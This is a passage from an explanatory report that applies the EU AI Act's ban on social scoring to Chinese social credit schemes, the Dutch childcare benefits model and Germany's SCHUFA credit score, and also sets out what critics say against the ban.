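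Local points schemes fall between the two. A resident's total reflects real events, but a customer who wants to know whether a decorator will finish the job learns little from the decorator's traffic tickets and blood donations. In *How the Types of Consequences in Social Scoring Systems Shape People's Perceptions*, Loefflad and Grossklags (2024) found that using a score for decisions unrelated to the scored behaviour strongly divided opinion between people with good scores and people with bad ones.

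### What nobody seems to have measured in Chinese cities

Results from students in Munich and Rotterdam can't show what happened in China. A direct test would compare how much residents trust one another in cities with and without schemes, before and after the schemes began. No such comparison seems to have been published, although researchers have used this method many times to study companies.

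Zuo Jingjing and two colleagues, writing in a Chinese management journal in 2023, studied heavily polluting listed companies from 2012 to 2019. They found that companies in the official pilot areas broke environmental rules 13.49 percent less often, on average, than comparable companies elsewhere. The effect was stronger in places where people trusted others less in general, and in places with many dialects. They concluded that official institutions were making up for missing trust between people. This is consistent with assurance, which should matter most where trust is low. But they used trust only to compare places and did not test whether the pilots raised it.

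Han and Li (2026) used the pilots to study entrepreneurial spirit in listed companies from 2010 to 2023, and again found a positive effect. Fu, Chen and Sánchez-Ancochea studied people instead in *The Role of Digital Credit in Building Trust*, a case study of Sesame's effort to open up rented housing. Landlords and tenants are a good choice because each has to rely on a stranger for months. But a case study of one company's programme can't show how trust would have changed without it.

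National surveys are also little help in judging whether scoring makes people trust each other. The surveys that Steinhardt, Gong and Delhey combined cover the first years after the 2014 plan, but most respondents never had a local score, and incomes, education and policing changed over the same years.

Even a well-designed comparison of cities would have trouble finding an effect, because so few residents knew about the schemes. Suppose a scheme raised trust by 10 percentage points among residents who knew they were in it and had no effect on the rest. If 11 percent knew, as in Kostka's survey, average trust in the city would rise by only 1.1 points. Researchers would need about 32,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. A survey of 1,000 people per city would probably find nothing, even if the scheme had worked among those who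 knew about it.

Researchers could learn more by asking residents whether they knew their score, and by watching what people do. They could start at Rongcheng's pedestrian crossings, because drivers there can now opt out of scoring but still face traffic police and fines. If drivers who have opted out stop for pedestrians as often as they did when they could lose points, either the points were unnecessary or stopping has become a habit. If they stop less often, the points gave pedestrians an assurance that ended when the drivers opted out.

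## The European ban on social scoring, tried on the Chinese cases

In November 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, as UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported. They agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them worse because of the rating. China backed the text, according to IAPP's *UNESCO approves AI ethics recommendations*.

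This required little of China, since states apply the recommendation voluntarily. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) notes that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for mass surveillance. Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the guidelines, called such technologies "invasive" but named no country, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. Chinese officials could also sign without contradicting themselves, because their social credit system had no national score and used very little AI.

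The European Union went further and made some social scoring illegal.

### How the ban took shape

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned public authorities from using AI to score people's "trustworthiness" if the score led to unfair treatment. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a legal analysis, interpreted a trustworthy person as someone who won't let others down through bad faith or incompetence, and concluded that the draft would cover many existing scores. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts that Europe's data protection authorities supported a ban that year because they thought social scoring could lead to discrimination.

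National governments and the European Parliament then extended the ban to companies. Grady (2023), in *Extending AI Act's Ban on Social Scoring to the Private Sector*, objected that this would hurt consumers, and called the Chinese system that had prompted the ban a myth. The final law of 2024 covers both public and private scoring and no longer mentions trustworthiness. Dropping that word made the ban wider but vaguer, because "trustworthiness" at least suggested a judgement of character, while the law's term, "social behaviour", could describe almost anything people do around others.

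The ban is in Article 5(1)(c) of the Act and has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, offenders have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, as Leung (2026) explains in a guide for financial firms.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the ban on social scoring in place. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amendment added two more bans to Article 5, and these took effect on 2 December 2026. Regulators' attention that year was on AI-generated sexualised images. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists formal investigations into such images by the Commission and by British and Irish regulators.

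### What makes a score illegal

A practice breaks Article 5(1)(c) only if it meets all of these conditions:

- someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system;
- the system evaluates or classifies people, singly or in groups, over a period of time;
- it does this from their social behaviour, or from personal traits that it knows, infers or predicts;
- the score leads to worse treatment;
- the treatment takes place in a social context unrelated to the source of the data, or is "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity".

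The Act counts software as AI only if it infers from its input how to produce a prediction, recommendation or decision. The law's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so a spreadsheet that deducts five points for each traffic ticket is not AI. The definition does cover a program that learns from thousands of drivers' records how much a ticket should count.

The European Commission published its interpretation of the other conditions in February 2025, in *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices*.

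The Commission reads most of the conditions broadly. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and personal traits include income, address and type of car. Treatment can count as worse even if it does no measurable harm, for example when an agency picks someone out for an extra inspection. Adding a human assessment doesn't make an illegal score legal if the score still plays an important part in the decision. The ban can apply whether the agency made the score itself or got it from a company.

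Two of the European Commission's insurance examples best illustrate the requirement of an unrelated context. A car insurer may charge a customer more because a device in the car shows that he speeds, provided the increase is proportionate, but a life insurer may not use AI to raise customers' premiums based on bank data about their spending that is irrelevant to their insurance.

Rewards are harder to classify. The Commission thinks the ban may cover preferential treatment, such as priority for housing, because it leaves other people worse off. But it allows an online shop to give faster refunds to customers who buy a lot and return little, because everyone else can still use the normal process. These examples are consistent if the test is whether the reward uses up something scarce. Suppose 300 families apply for 100 public flats. If the city houses high scorers first, each flat they get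 is one fewer for low scorers.

### Four Chinese schemes under the European test

The AI Act doesn't govern schemes run in China for people in China. But a European city, court, company or regulator could copy any of these schemes, and lawyers would then have to apply Article 5(1)(c) to the copy.

| Scheme | Does it use AI? | Does it rate people? | Is the treatment of a banned kind? | Likely result |
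|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rongcheng's points, 2016 rules | No, staff apply a fixed table | Yes | Yes | Legal under the ban |
| Courts' list of defaulters | No, a court decides | Yes, with a label | Partly | Legal under the ban |
| Sesame Credit | Yes | Yes | Depends on the use | Some uses illegal |
| Company grades | Mostly no | Mostly no | Sometimes | Legal under the ban, with possible exceptions |

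Under its 2016 rules, *Rongcheng* met every condition of the European ban except the use of AI. The city rated residents over time on their social behaviour, and those rated C could lose welfare benefits for conduct that had nothing to do with welfare. The European Commission's guidelines describe an imaginary municipality that does much the same with AI. Its residents lose benefits partly because they volunteer too little, return library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day.

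But Rongcheng's staff worked from a published list of points, and Kuo finds that most Chinese social credit schemes have stayed at this "basic counting level". If the city trained a model to set the deductions and kept the same penalties, the ban would almost certainly apply, though the change would make little difference to a resident who loses her benefits.

Suzhou, a city of 10.6 million people near Shanghai, came closer to using AI. It worked with Ant, Sesame's owner, on a score that draws on 243 items of information and gives residents up to 200 points. According to Kuo, the city combines the items using the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare criteria two at a time and a formula turns their judgements into weights. If officials set all the weights this way, the software infers very little, and Suzhou's score may escape the ban too.

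Rongcheng's present rules would be harder to judge, even if they used AI. The ban would probably allow the free bus travel, but it might not allow the minimum grade for teaching jobs, because that rations scarce jobs using records that may have no connection with teaching.

The *courts' list* falls outside the ban mainly because a court decides each case without AI. The court also looks at how someone has responded to a particular judgment, which is narrower than evaluating the person's behaviour over time. The list's lack of numbers doesn't exempt it, because the Commission counts a label as a score and "judgment defaulter" is a label.

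If AI chose the names, each penalty would have to pass the test separately. The flight ban probably would, but the ban on costly private schools might not. Kuo also reports that some courts have had phone companies replace a debtor's ringing tone with a message telling callers about the listing. That would be hard to defend as a proportionate response to a small debt.

*Sesame Credit* is the only one of the four that clearly uses AI to rate people. Kuo describes about 10,000 variables and several machine-learning methods, including random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Whether the score was legal would depend on what each business used it for. A camera shop that waives deposits for people who pay their bills is using related data to judge a real risk. Free hotel breakfasts resemble the online shop's faster refunds. A dating site that ranked people by their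 payment records would have much more trouble showing a connection between those records and dating.

The score's data would also be a problem. According to Kuo, personal relationships make up 5 percent of the score. If that share applies to the whole 600-point range, a user's friends could change the score by up to 30 points, enough to drop someone from 620 to below the 600 needed for some deposit waivers. A European lender could not assess a loan this way, because the EU's consumer credit rules forbid lenders to take such information from social networks.

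Sesame also helped enforce the courts' list. Kuo reports that in the first five months, Sesame and its partners blocked 130,000 transactions or applications by listed debtors, and more than 5,300 debtors paid. Being blocked was harsher than losing a deposit waiver, but the ban would probably not apply because the penalty followed from a court's finding, not from Sesame's score.

*Company grades* fall outside the ban because it protects human beings. The European Commission excludes ratings of companies in principle, even when they indirectly affect individuals, unless a company's score combines ratings of its employees and directly affects those employees. A self-employed trader is a human being, so an AI grade for a one-woman dye business could count as a rating of the woman.

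If a European regulator copied the Chinese risk index that counted a young legal representative against a company, and the index rated only the company, a young manager would probably have to rely on discrimination law rather than the ban on social scoring.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority began using a self-learning model in 2013 to score applications for childcare benefit on their risk of error or fraud. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

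The check was ruinous for many families. Officials could demand a whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. They also denied a normal repayment plan to parents they labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. The affair harmed tens of thousands of families, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

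The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a different system that linked government databases to look for welfare fraud. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.

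The childcare model would very probably break Article 5(1)(c) today. It was an AI system that classified people by personal traits, and a high score led to an inspection. Citizenship is not evidence of fraud, so the treatment was unjustified. The European Commission uses a thinly disguised version of the case as an example of a system prohibited on both grounds, unrelated context and disproportionate treatment.

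However, the ban would have removed only part of the harm. The model selected families for checks, but officials and courts decided what a mistake would cost, so a family picked at random could have faced the same ruinous bill. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the benefits law until October 2019.

### SCHUFA's credit score

SCHUFA is Germany's best-known private credit agency. Its score estimates how likely someone is to pay, based on how people with similar characteristics have paid. Banks use the score to decide on loans, and landlords and phone companies also check people's SCHUFA records.

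An applicant turned down by a lender asked SCHUFA what data it held on them and how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. The applicant complained to the regional data protection authority and, when it declined to take the complaint further, went to court.

The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 generally protects people from decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise companies could avoid the rule by having one calculate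 the score and another apply it. Such scoring is still allowed with the person's explicit consent, where a contract requires it, or under a law that includes safeguards.

On the same day, the court ruled that private agencies such as SCHUFA may not keep records of court-ordered releases from debt for longer than the public insolvency register does. The register deleted these records after six months, while SCHUFA kept them for three years. China's credit repair rules deal with a similar problem, since copies of an official record can remain elsewhere after the original is deleted.

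The ban still allows credit scoring. The European Commission accepts that a score like SCHUFA's can evaluate personal traits, but allows lenders to use scores based on income, debts and other relevant financial facts. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) similarly distinguishes credit scoring, which analyses financial flows, from social scoring, which uses behaviour from many contexts with no obvious bearing on the decision. A bank that refused a mortgage because of unrelated personal traits would still break the ban.

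Whether a score is legal can also depend on who uses it. A landlord has an obvious interest in whether a tenant pays bills, but an employer hiring a gardener has much less. An AI credit score that a bank can legally use could therefore be illegal to use in hiring.

AI credit scoring instead counts as "high-risk", which means it is allowed but has to meet extra requirements. The EU has postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

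### Does the ban target an imaginary China?

Critics say that European lawmakers banned a system that doesn't exist and left alone the scoring that Europeans live with. MIT Technology Review's *The AI myth Western lawmakers get wrong* (2022) made the first criticism while the law was still being negotiated. Legal commentary from the time is evidence for it. Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited practices under the draft AI Act* said that AI let the Chinese authorities monitor citizens in all areas of life and give each a social score. Even the European Commission's 2025 guidelines describe an imaginary government, much like the popular picture of China, that rates citizens on their friends, purchases and online activity and then restricts their travel.

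Genicot (2025) explains in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* that European agencies and companies already score people to judge their credit, monitor their work and look for fraud or terrorism, and that the Act is not meant to prohibit such scoring. Genicot also found that the EU's legislators hardly debated social scoring. That may be why they never settled how it differs from the scoring they wanted to keep.

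The Chinese cases support much of the criticism. Rongcheng's old rules came closest to what lawmakers feared, but they would have escaped the ban on a technicality. The Chinese system that best fits the ban is the police's Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, which isn't part of social credit. Kuo describes how it gathers facts such as people's religious dress, beard length and electricity use and flags behaviour as suspicious. If its software infers suspicion instead of just applying fixed rules, it meets every condition of the ban. The lawmakers were therefore wrong about which Chinese system to worry about, but a government that uses personal data to single people out for harsh treatment does exist.

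The better reply is that the ban covers real European practices, whatever inspired it. Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Ban Social Scoring* (2023), a joint appeal with other groups, argued that many systems for detecting welfare fraud were social scoring and that classing them as high-risk was not enough. The European Commission later accepted part of this argument in its guidelines. An agency may look for fraud using data relevant to the benefit, but not a claimant's internet connection or a spouse's nationality. The guidelines also mention a Polish system that profiled unemployed people. Genicot thinks the ban's flexible wording could make it a useful addition to Article 22.

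Critics can answer that Europe had already stopped the worst of these systems without the ban. Data protection law was enforced against the Dutch model's use of nationality, human rights law ended SyRI, and Poland abandoned its profiling after it was ruled unconstitutional. But these decisions came after people had been scored, sometimes for years. The AI Act also forbids companies to sell such a system, and the Commission expects suppliers and users to show inspectors that their data are relevant. The maximum fixed fine is nearly 13 times what the Dutch tax authority paid, although each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

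The flexible wording makes it hard to tell in advance what is illegal. The European Commission thinks the ban may apply to an authority that monitors refugees in a camp to judge who might run away. Yet it allows officials to use records of refugees' behaviour in the camp when deciding on resettlement or jobs. It is not obvious why obeying camp rules is relevant to where someone should live.

"Unrelated" is also ambiguous. Suppose people who marry young default slightly less often. Age at marriage is then statistically related to lending, though many people would still think it is none of the bank's business. If any correlation makes data related, a lender with a good enough model can justify using almost anything. If correlation isn't enough, courts will have to decide on other grounds which parts of life a lender may look into.

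The two tests in Article 5(1)(c) resemble China's 2020 instruction that penalties be relevant and proportionate. The Chinese instruction is harder to enforce in court but broader, since it covers scoring by a clerk with a spreadsheet as well as by a machine-learning model.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives Europeans some protection from a clerk's spreadsheet too, because it applies to automated decisions whether or not they involve AI. Suppose a European city copied Rongcheng's table and had a computer add up the points. If the education office relied heavily on the resulting grade to reject a teacher, she could not use the ban on social scoring, but after the SCHUFA ruling she would have a good argument that the grade itself was an unlawful automated decision.
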